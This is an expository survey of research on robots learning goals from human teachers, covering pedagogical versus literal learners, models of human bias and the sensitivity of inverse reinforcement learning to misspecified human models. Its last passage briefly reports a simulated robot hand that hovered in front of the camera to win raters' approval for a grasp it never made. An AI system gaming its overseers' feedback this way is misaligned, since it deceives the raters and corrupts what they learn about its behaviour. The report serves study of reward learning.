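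The equations resemble the ones Shafto and colleagues used for teaching, but here the human's goal is to get a meal made, and the human teaches only as far as that helps. In the simulated kitchen, soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both the human and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

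In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially favors salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A literal robot doesn't infer from this what she wants, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot, Fisac and colleagues' term for a pedagogical learner, infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it makes soup. The human acts identically in both cases, so the gain here comes entirely from how the robot interprets her.

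Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the pair would cook the right meal out of four recipes.

| How reliably the human picks better actions | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogical human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

A blind guess among four recipes would be right 25% of the time, so neither robot learns much from a human with β = 1. The pragmatic robot relies on what the human didn't do, but a human this erratic leaves things undone for no reason.

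The 97% comes from a simulated human that exactly matches the robot's model, following the same equations with the β that the robot assumes. Both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Fisac and colleagues also point out that there can be more than one fixed point. If the human has a blue button and a red one, blue could mean "fetch the blue object", but a pair that both took it to mean "fetch the red object" would do just as well. A person and a robot that settled on different conventions would fail every time.

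These equations take a lot of computing to solve. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one round of reasoning about each other is enough. In their example, one block stands on another, and the human and the robot each add a block. The human wants one of two shapes. The low shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top.

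Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the low shape, and the human places her block beside the stack. Someone building the low shape would always do this, and someone building the tall one would do it half the time. A literal robot's belief in the low shape rises only to 40%, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is sure she wants the tall shape. She gets the tall shape either way, however rational the robot assumes she is.

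A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. It therefore takes a block beside the stack to mean the low shape. Starting with the top block adds no work, since the tall shape takes the same two blocks in either order. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signal that adds no work, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result.

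Lazarski and Fisac present this as an answer to the worry that pragmatic robots depend too much on their model of the human. They argue that the pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model is accurate, so she has a way to get either shape. This is an advantage if she knows about the signal, but the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one if she doesn't. Suppose a quarter of people want the low shape and everyone places blocks without thinking about the robot. The pragmatic robot then builds the right shape 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the literal robot. If everyone signals, the pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time and the literal robot still 75%. Lazarski and Fisac computed their example without testing it on people, so we don't know which case is closer to reality.

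### Robots that practise being understood

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), one simulated robot arm teaches another to arrange three coloured blocks in 35 different ways. Many demonstrations are ambiguous. If the green and red blocks are together, moving the blue block to them could mean "put blue next to green" or "put blue next to red". A better teacher who wanted blue next to green would move the green block to the blue one.

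To produce such a teacher, they gave it an extra reward in training whenever it could recognise its own goal from its movements. In situations chosen to invite confusion, this cut the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64% to 9%. They also gave some of the learners this reward. A learner infers the goal of a demonstration by working out which goal would have made it act the same way, so a learner whose own movements are easy to tell apart should find the teacher's easier to tell apart too.

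The table shows the share of demonstrated goals that the learner recognised, multiplied by the share of goals it could reach.

| Demonstrations per goal | Neither robot had the extra reward | Teacher only | Learner only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

With the extra reward, the pair needed 100 demonstrations per goal to reach a score that the ordinary pair reached with 500. The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than 100 per goal, none of the pairs mastered every goal. But 100 demonstrations for each of the 35 goals is 3,500 in total, far more than a person would tolerate.

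At 100 demonstrations, training the learner helped more than training the teacher. The learner treats the teacher as a copy of itself, which is why it also did well with the ordinary teacher. It has no model of a teacher who is trying to be clear, so it isn't a pedagogical learner in the usual sense. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the rectangle game, where a helpful teacher made most of the examples unnecessary.

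The learner's use of itself as a model of the teacher was reasonable for these robots, because both had the same kind of arm, the same goals and similar training. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right. A person with two hands and different habits would match the learner much less closely. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues instead trained a separate neural network to name the goal, recognition of the clearer demonstrations fell from 69% to 46% with 100 demonstrations per goal, but only from 85% to 82% with 1,000. Using itself as the model is evidently a good shortcut for the learner when data are scarce.

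### Teaching text patterns

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, started from lessons that people had written. They recruited 40 online workers, dropped one whose internet address had appeared before, and asked the other 39 to help teach a friend four rules about strings of text:

- The string consists of three or more a's and nothing else.
- It consists of exactly five digits.
- It ends in "s".
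- It begins and ends with square brackets.

Programmers write such patterns as regular expressions. Most of the workers had never used these, so they were given the rules in plain English. They could give as many examples as they liked, each labelled as fitting the rule or not. Lessons had 1 to 13 examples, with about equal numbers that fitted and didn't. Averaged over the four rules, 6.6% of the labels were wrong.

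Teachers favoured near misses, such as a string with an opening bracket but no closing one. They often made these by editing a string that fitted the rule, so "12345" might come just before "1234A". Ouyang and Frank grouped strings within two edits of each other and found 3.27 groups per lesson, compared with about 5 if the strings had been mixed at random. Of 130 groups, 102 began with a string that fitted the rule. Teachers also tended to finish one group before starting the next. People who taught rectangles hadn't paired their points this way, so the style may be specific to more complicated rules.

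Ouyang and Frank showed each lesson to ten other people. Many could state the rule from a few examples, although results varied a lot between rules and between lessons, some of which contained only one string. Some learners also came up with rules the researchers hadn't considered, such as five digits in increasing order.

They then built two machine learners. The literal one starts with a preference for short patterns and lowers its belief in a pattern for every label that the pattern contradicts. The pedagogical one uses a model of someone teaching the literal learner:

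P_teacher(lesson | pattern) ∝ [brevity of lesson × P_literal(pattern | lesson)]^α

Suppose every example that fits the rule has brackets at both ends. These examples are consistent with the simpler rule "begins with a bracket", but someone teaching that rule would probably have included an example without a closing bracket. Unlike a literal learner, a pedagogical learner can take this into account.

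In the most favourable setting, the pedagogical learner gave the right pattern a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner on the same lessons. It generally did better across the settings tested and was never clearly worse. It had no advantage at α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used throughout, perhaps because real teachers favour the most helpful examples more strongly than that value assumes. It also had no advantage when it was so tolerant of wrong labels that it hardly learned from any label.

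The result is promising, but the test was easy. For each rule, the learner chose among only three patterns, the right one and two that the researchers had made up to resemble it. The literal learner's score of 0.25 is below the 0.33 expected from random guessing, probably because several of the wrong patterns were shorter than the right one.

The teacher model also had a lot of help. Nobody can list every lesson a person might give, so Ouyang and Frank used the lessons they had collected, including the test lessons, and gathered more for the wrong patterns. People produced these lessons, so the teacher wasn't a copy of the learner's model, but the learner already had samples of what people write for each of the three answers. Ouyang and Frank call the work a proof of concept. It tests accuracy on fixed lessons, so it doesn't measure how many examples the method saves.

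### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

A learner with thousands of adjustable numbers can't compare a short list of hypotheses. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, designed a method for learners that improve by gradient descent, which means nudging every number a little in the direction that reduces the error on the latest example. At each step the teacher receives 20 random examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the target. The learner reports its current predictions so that the teacher can follow its progress, and then makes two adjustments:

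new ν = ν − η × g(x) − 2βη² × (g(x) − ḡ)

Here ν stands for the learner's numbers, x is the chosen example, and g(x) is the direction in which the error on x grows fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step. ḡ is the average of g over the 20 examples, with more weight on those the learner estimates the teacher was likely to pick. The middle term is ordinary learning. The last term compares the chosen example with the ones the teacher passed over, and moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen one. If β is zero, the learner treats the teacher's choice as random, and the last term disappears.

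Yuan and colleagues tested this on regression, image classification, simplifying equations and learning the rewards on a map. An ordinary learner did noticeably but only modestly better with a helpful teacher than with random examples. With the same teacher, the teacher-aware learner had converged within 2,000 steps, when the ordinary learner was still far from converging in most tasks. The teacher-aware learner beat the ordinary one even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over.

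Some of this speed may come simply from bigger steps. The learning rate was 0.001 and β was around 10,000, so the last term's multiplier was about 0.02, twenty times the ordinary one. All the learners had the same learning rate, and an ordinary learner with a higher one might have closed part of the gap.

The programmed teacher chose examples using almost the same formula that the learner assumed, but the two often described the same example with different features, such as the outputs of two different image networks. In another test, the teacher always picked the least helpful example. A learner with β set to a negative value to match this could still learn well, while an ordinary learner barely improved. This learner has to start with the right sign, unlike the dog-training program that worked out its trainer's habit.

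Twenty university students then took the teacher's place. Each saw a map of 25 squares, coloured to show which were good, bad or neutral, beside a second map of what the learner currently believed. At each step they chose the most helpful of ten randomly placed arrows, each showing the learner which way to go from one square. Every student taught both kinds of learner on the same five maps, and no one told them to follow the program's formula. The teacher-aware learner ended up with more accurate estimates of the rewards and collected more reward on all five maps, although it learned less from students than from the programmed teacher.

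This is some of the best evidence that a rough teacher model can help when the teachers are real people, but the task suited the model unusually well. The students could see what the learner believed, and they had only ten options, all of which the learner could also see.

### An assistant that helps people build houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the cooperative game to a much larger problem. Earlier tests had about ten possible goals or fewer, while theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ because the goal is a house in the block-building game Minecraft. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of the house. Each correct change to the building scores a point and each wrong one loses a point.

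With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues separated predicting from acting. Their neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A planner then uses these predictions to try out possible moves before choosing one.

Training needed far more games than people could play, so it had to use a model of human players instead. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two chose actions to maximise reward, one of them approximating the Boltzmann choice rule. Three copied the actions of five real players, recorded over 18 games, and three more combined copying with planning. The table shows both reward-maximising models, one that only copies, and one that combines copying with planning.

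| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, roughly Boltzmann | 12.2 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by planning | 6.9 | 100% |
| Copies people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Copies people and plans | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that maximise reward build much faster than people and predict them badly. The models that only copy people predict them well, but small errors accumulate and slow the building. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their main assistant with the model that combines copying with planning.

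Working alone, that human model took 245 building actions to complete about 90% of a house. With the assistant it took 179, or 27% fewer, and completed slightly more of the house. Two other assistants, trained to imitate human players much as language models are trained on sample text, reduced the count by only four or five actions. The test used the same human model as the training, so this was another exact match, although the houses were not ones used in training.

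Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They especially liked that when they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks as a correction, the new assistant removed the others like them.

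The benefit here came from an accurate model of how people build. The model didn't assume that people choose their actions to teach, so the result supports inferring goals from behaviour but doesn't show that the assistant would benefit from assuming that people are trying to teach it. The saving was also in work rather than in the number of examples.

### The teacher's picture of the learner

A teacher can only choose examples well if she knows what the learner has already understood. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) measured what happens when she doesn't. Their simulated robot learns from pairs of arrangements in which one is better than the other. A robot that picks its own pairs can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average, as with the dial, while a teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules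 out, say, three quarters of them.

The number of pairs the robot needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward. For a reward with 20 features, their rates work out as follows.

| Who picks the pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The robot | 32 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot believes | 16 |
| Four teachers in turn, each unaware of the others' lessons | 22 |
| The same four, after the robot corrects their picture of it | 19 |

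A perfectly informed teacher halves the number of pairs the robot needs, but teachers with out-of-date information lose over a third of that reduction. To recover some of this loss, the robot keeps a model of what each teacher thinks the robot knows. At the start of a teacher's turn, it shows her the fact about its beliefs that would most correct her misunderstanding of them.

Mirenzi and Admoni tested these corrections on 101 people, who taught a simulated robot to lay a table. They took turns with a programmed teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The corrections brought the robot closer to the right arrangement than either no feedback or a plain summary of its beliefs did, but both effects were small. The corrections weren't significantly better than the plain summary when only the improvement from people's own turns was counted. The published analysis leaves out the conditions in which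 the robot picked the pairs, so it doesn't show whether the twofold advantage holds with human teachers.

People can misjudge a learner even when nobody else is teaching it. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Someone teaching a rule about colour may keep placing red and blue cards and forget to show that shape doesn't matter. The learner models such biases. When it detects one, it tells the teacher its best guess at the rule and which other rule is still possible. Among the 30 people in the analysis, teachers chose more informative cards with this learner than with versions that didn't model the teacher's beliefs, even though those versions could also make two statements at a time.

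The opposite approach is to train the person and leave the robot's learning algorithm unchanged, which requires no model of the teacher. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a simulation in which every demonstration completed the task, yet differences in path, angle or timing lowered the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average. The paper also describes an experiment with 20 novices, some of whom practised with guidance in augmented reality. Robots taught by the trained novices had success rates 63 percentage points higher on moving blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task than robots taught by the untrained ones, without any extra demonstrations. Two months later, with no refresher, the trained group still had an advantage of 24 to 39 points on new tasks.

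### How much of the gain needs a matching teacher

Two of these studies directly tested whether the learner's assumptions about its teacher have to match the teacher's behavior. Yuan and colleagues replaced their students with a program that picked arrows at random. The teacher-aware learner lost its entire advantage, and its results became much more variable, because it kept treating those choices as meaningful. Its advantage therefore depended completely on a teacher who tried to help, but the teacher didn't have to follow the exact formula the learner assumed. The students didn't follow it, and the teacher-aware learner still learned better from them than the ordinary learner did.

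Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with a mixture of copying and planning did best. This result is a problem for much of the work on teacher models, which assumes a rational or Boltzmann-rational human because the equations are convenient.

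A robot in a real kitchen is therefore unlikely to show a gap like 97% against 46%. Fisac and colleagues obtained that figure with a simulated human who behaved as the robot's model assumed, and even that human helped little at β = 1. With real people, the gains came from models built from human data or from a task that left people few ways to depart from the model. But when Milli and Dragan tested literal and pedagogical robots on the coloured-tile routes that people had taken, the literal robots did as well or better.

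## What a wrong model of the teacher costs

Watching people, even for a long time, helps a designer find the right model of the teacher only if the designer already assumes something about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Suppose a woman always walks on the pavement, even where walking on the grass is allowed. She may prefer the pavement and be good at getting what she prefers. She may not care where she walks and keep to the pavement out of habit. Or she may love grass but always take the route she likes least. All three explanations predict the same walks, so we can't tell which is right by watching more of her walks.

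Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine her reward function. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. Even a robot that knows exactly what she would do in every situation, written π, knows only that p(R) = π. Every reward function satisfies this equation when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

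If a teacher chooses perfectly, many reward functions fit her behaviour, but a robot can narrow them down by watching her in different environments. This doesn't help if the robot assumes nothing about her planner, the process that turns her reward function into choices, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits her behaviour in the new environments too. Whatever the robot then does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

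The usual remedy when several explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Such a program needs only one more step to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three useless explanations come very close to that minimum:

- Every outcome is worth zero, and the planner always produces π.
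- Whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever she does is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

An explanation that most people would accept is probably longer. It would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she is willing to pay, and why the shift is bigger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so her behaviour doesn't settle which of her choices are irrational. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the acceptable explanation is very short.

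Their stronger argument is that if a planner and a reward function fit the teacher's behaviour, negating both gives a pair that fits it equally well. The negated pair takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish a teacher who pursues her goals fairly well from one who pursues the opposite goals equally badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and can't get these from observation. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. So inferring goals isn't hopeless, but the result always depends partly on what the designer assumed.

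### Learning people's biases

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A robot that assumes she overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

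Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the bias from data, by training a neural network to act as the planner. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of those tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming a specific bias, although the same person may well have different biases at work and at home.

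They tested the idea on simulated demonstrators moving around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which was more likely to choose better moves than worse ones but didn't always do so. The table shows the share of the available reward a robot earned when it planned with the rewards it had inferred, averaged separately over the six noisy demonstrators and the six without noise.

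| Robot's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% |
| Neural planner, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Neural planner, learned by starting close to optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes close to optimal | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a demonstrator's bias helps, but that the inaccuracy of neural planners hurts performance far more than learning the bias improves it. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though its model was wrong for five of the six. With noise, the exact planner did about half as well as the planner learned from known rewards. Real people are noisy, so the results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. But the method used 8,000 demonstrations,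 and the version that learned from known rewards was given the true rewards for 7,000 of them.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much a person's bias affects reward inference with how much misunderstanding that bias does. In its simulations, a robot that correctly modeled the type of irrationality could often infer rewards well. A robot that always assumed the Boltzmann choice rule did much worse, by far more than the differences between the biases could explain. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small prize nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a big one. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the small prize must be worth nearly as much as the big one, because otherwise she would have gone further.

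### How small errors grow

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to mathematical work on this question, argues that if the error in the reward isn't roughly proportional to the error in the model, researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning.

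The mathematical results are discouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a person likes grass 0.02 points more than pavement. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she chooses grass 50.5% of the time. Someone who dislikes grass by the same amount chooses it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the robot's model of her behaviour therefore reverses the preference it infers, a distance of 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. They prove that the same can happen with any model in which a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour, including every model with a Boltzmann rule. However, this particular mistake would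 do her little harm, because she only slightly prefers grass. The scale ignores the strength of a preference, so it makes such errors look worse than they are.

A slightly wrong discount factor γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less, can cause a mistake the teacher would care about more. Suppose visiting a shop gains her 990 points now and loses her 1,000 tomorrow. She also dislikes the shop, which takes away another 5 points. Her γ is 0.98, so tomorrow's loss counts as 980, and she goes because the visit is worth 990 − 980 − 5 = 5 points to her. A robot that knows about the 990 and the 1,000 but assumes γ = 0.99 calculates that they cancel out exactly. When she goes, it wrongly infers that she likes the shop.

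If the gain and loss were ten times larger, an error of only 0.001 in γ would have the same effect, and there is no limit on these amounts in the proof. Skalse and Abate show that a robot using one discount factor to interpret a person who uses another has no guarantee of getting within a distance of 0.5, however close the two factors are. They prove the same when the robot is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. For example, a bet that wins or loses 1,000 points is worth nothing on average at even odds but 20 points if the chance of winning is 51%.

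Errors in β do no harm by this measure. Skalse and Abate had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a Boltzmann robot with the wrong β still ranks all ways of behaving correctly. They assume that the robot has seen enough to know the person's behaviour exactly, in which case a wrong β only scales all the rewards up or down together. The robot in the lawn example had seen only one walk, so the wrong β made it far too sure.

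These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and few people face choices like the one at the shop. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but that works only if the designer doesn't rule out the true one.

### Taking a literal person for a teacher

A designer who wants to use a pedagogical robot has to decide whether people are teaching at all. Milli and Dragan compare the two ways of getting this wrong. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ a robot that responds to her as well as possible. H₁ is a pedagogical human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. U(H, R) is the score a human and a robot earn together, such as how accurately the robot infers the goal. Milli and Dragan prove that

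U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The human in this proof only has to avoid making things worse when she tries to teach, even if she isn't rational. A literal robot with a teacher therefore always does at least as well as a pedagogical robot with a literal human, and Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice.

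That conclusion needs more than the ranking, because the two mismatched pairs contain different humans and the designer chooses only the robot. The literal robot may come out ahead simply because it has the more helpful human. The designer needs to know how much each robot would lose with the same human:

Loss from treating a teacher as literal: L₁ = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)

Loss from treating a literal human as a teacher: L₀ = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)

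By the ranking, neither loss is negative, but either could be the larger. If a share q of people teach and the rest are literal, the pedagogical robot is better on average when q × L₁ is more than (1 − q) × L₀, or

q > L₀ / (L₀ + L₁)

The lawn example and the block-building game of Lazarski and Fisac give different results. On the lawn, the score is 1 minus the square of the probability that the robot gives to the wrong rule, averaged over both rules. Averaging the probability of the right rule instead would reward overconfidence, so the literal robot would no longer be the best response to a literal human, and the ranking would fail. For the blocks, the score is how often the robot builds the right shape.

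| | Lawn | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical human, pedagogical robot | 0.94 + 0.06 = 1.00 | 100% |
| Pedagogical human, literal robot | 0.94 | 75% |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0.83 | 75% |
| Literal human, pedagogical robot | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| Share of teachers needed to justify a pedagogical robot | 60% | 33% |

The ranking holds in both columns. On the lawn, the pedagogical robot loses more from a wrong guess (0.083) than the literal robot (0.056), so it is the better choice only if most people teach. With the blocks, the literal robot loses twice as much as the pedagogical one, so the pedagogical robot is better if more than a third of people teach. A designer therefore needs some idea of the task and of how many people teach to choose the safer robot.

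### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes that 60 people had taken across Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. Half of these people had been showing the rules to someone else. The robots had to guess which of eight sets of rules was true. The pedagogical robot had some advantages. It used a leading model of a teacher from cognitive science, with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen because they matched people's routes well.

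When simulated teachers followed that model exactly, the pedagogical robot beat the literal one, as it had in the simulated kitchen. With real people, the literal robot did better when they were only doing the task and slightly better when they were trying to teach, though the second difference was not statistically significant. A designer using these data would choose the literal robot however many people were trying to teach.

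Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogical model better described each person. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogical model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those meant to be teaching. The other 30% may have misunderstood the instructions, not bothered to teach, or taught in a way the model didn't capture.

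Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which only 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogical model and the rest were literal. The pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogical robot was still more accurate, so literal teachers explain only part of its poor result with real people. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogical robot more than the literal one, but Milli and Dragan don't know what these were.

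They also tried a more flexible model, in which each person follows the pedagogical model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best single value for the teaching group was α = 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 described people far better than either pure model, perhaps because each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the moves people made. The best value varied a lot between individuals, and many were close to 0 or 1.

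Giving the pedagogical robot this better-fitting mixture as its model of people made no difference to its accuracy. Tuning a teacher model until it predicts people's behaviour well may therefore not help a robot infer their goals.

The test was narrow, with only eight possible answers and routes from one kind of task, and Milli and Dragan counted only whether the robot's best guess was right. The routes were long enough to reveal most of the rules anyway, so interpreting them literally may have done the robot less harm. The results don't show how the two robots would compare after only a few steps, when a pedagogical robot should have the most to gain.

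Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach instead of making robots assume that people are teaching. The ranking supports this, since a literal robot does at least as well with a better teacher.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

A model can become better at predicting what people do while becoming worse at working out what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, adapted here to drinks. A guest wants either tea or coffee. The robot starts by giving each equal probability, then sees her reach for the teapot, fill the kettle or grind some beans. It has two possible models of guests.

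| | Teapot | Kettle | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Nine guests arrive. Of the three who want tea, two reach for the teapot and one fills the kettle. Of the six who want coffee, two fill the kettle and four grind beans.

Model A matches these proportions exactly and is the better predictor. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ that model B gives them.

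For inferring what guests want, the teapot and the beans don't matter, because both models interpret them correctly with certainty. Only the three guests who filled the kettle are in doubt. Under model A, the kettle is equally likely for either drink, so the robot gives each of these guests' true wishes a probability of 1/2. The combined probability is 1/8. Under model B, the kettle points to coffee with probability 2/3. This is right for two guests and wrong for one, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. Since 4/27 is about 0.148 and 1/8 is 0.125, the worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (The paper misprints the second figure as (1/3) × (2/3)³, or about 0.099, which would reverse the conclusion.)

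Model B does better here only because the robot's starting belief is wrong. Twice as many guests want coffee as tea, and model B's exaggerated link between kettles and coffee happens to compensate for the robot's error. If the robot had started with a probability of 2/3 for coffee, model A would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B only 16/125 (0.128). A model that describes behaviour perfectly can't do worse in this way if the starting beliefs are right. But when both models are imperfect, one may predict behaviour better because of details unrelated to the goal.

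In a more extreme case, one version of Shah and colleagues' neural planner learned the demonstrator's planner and rewards together, without first assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. On new maps, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 60% to 64% for the other neural planners. Yet a robot using the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the available reward. The planner had learned one of the useless explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which a strange planner and the wrong goals together reproduce the right behaviour.

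Later work suggests that improving the model usually helps when its errors are more ordinary. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with another worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost as the robot's model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. This person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely unless someone is trying to fool the robot.

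Hong and colleagues then prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once an option has become less attractive as the reward changes in one direction, further change in that direction never makes it more attractive again. Given this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Making the model more accurate lowers this limit in proportion.

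The limit can still be too high to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 400, which guarantees almost nothing. So the encouraging theorem conflicts less with Skalse and Abate's discouraging one than it seems to. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that the squared difference between two sets of numbers is a poor measure of how differently those sets rank behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

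The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more persuasive. Ten people played a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad, and a robot had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed they were expert pilots would misjudge where they were heading. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players and used it in place of a human player. They then gave the robot a series of models of the player, which mixed an expert pilot with this imitation in different proportions. As the imitation's share grew, the robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate.

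Mixing two models helped in the landing game but not on the coloured tiles. One likely reason is that each step in the landing game moved the robot's model directly towards the "human" in the test, whereas on the tiles both models were wrong about people in ways nobody had identified. The landing game also had only one unknown number, so the robot had few ways to arrive at a strange explanation of the human's behaviour. Still, a closer model of the human also seems to have helped in a much larger task, where the house-building assistants of Laidlaw and colleagues did better with human models based on real players.

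### Raters who cannot see everything

People who rate an AI system's work may also be wrong about what it did. In one experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people approved because it looked like a grasp. A learner that assumes they approved of what the hand actually did will infer that people like hovering.

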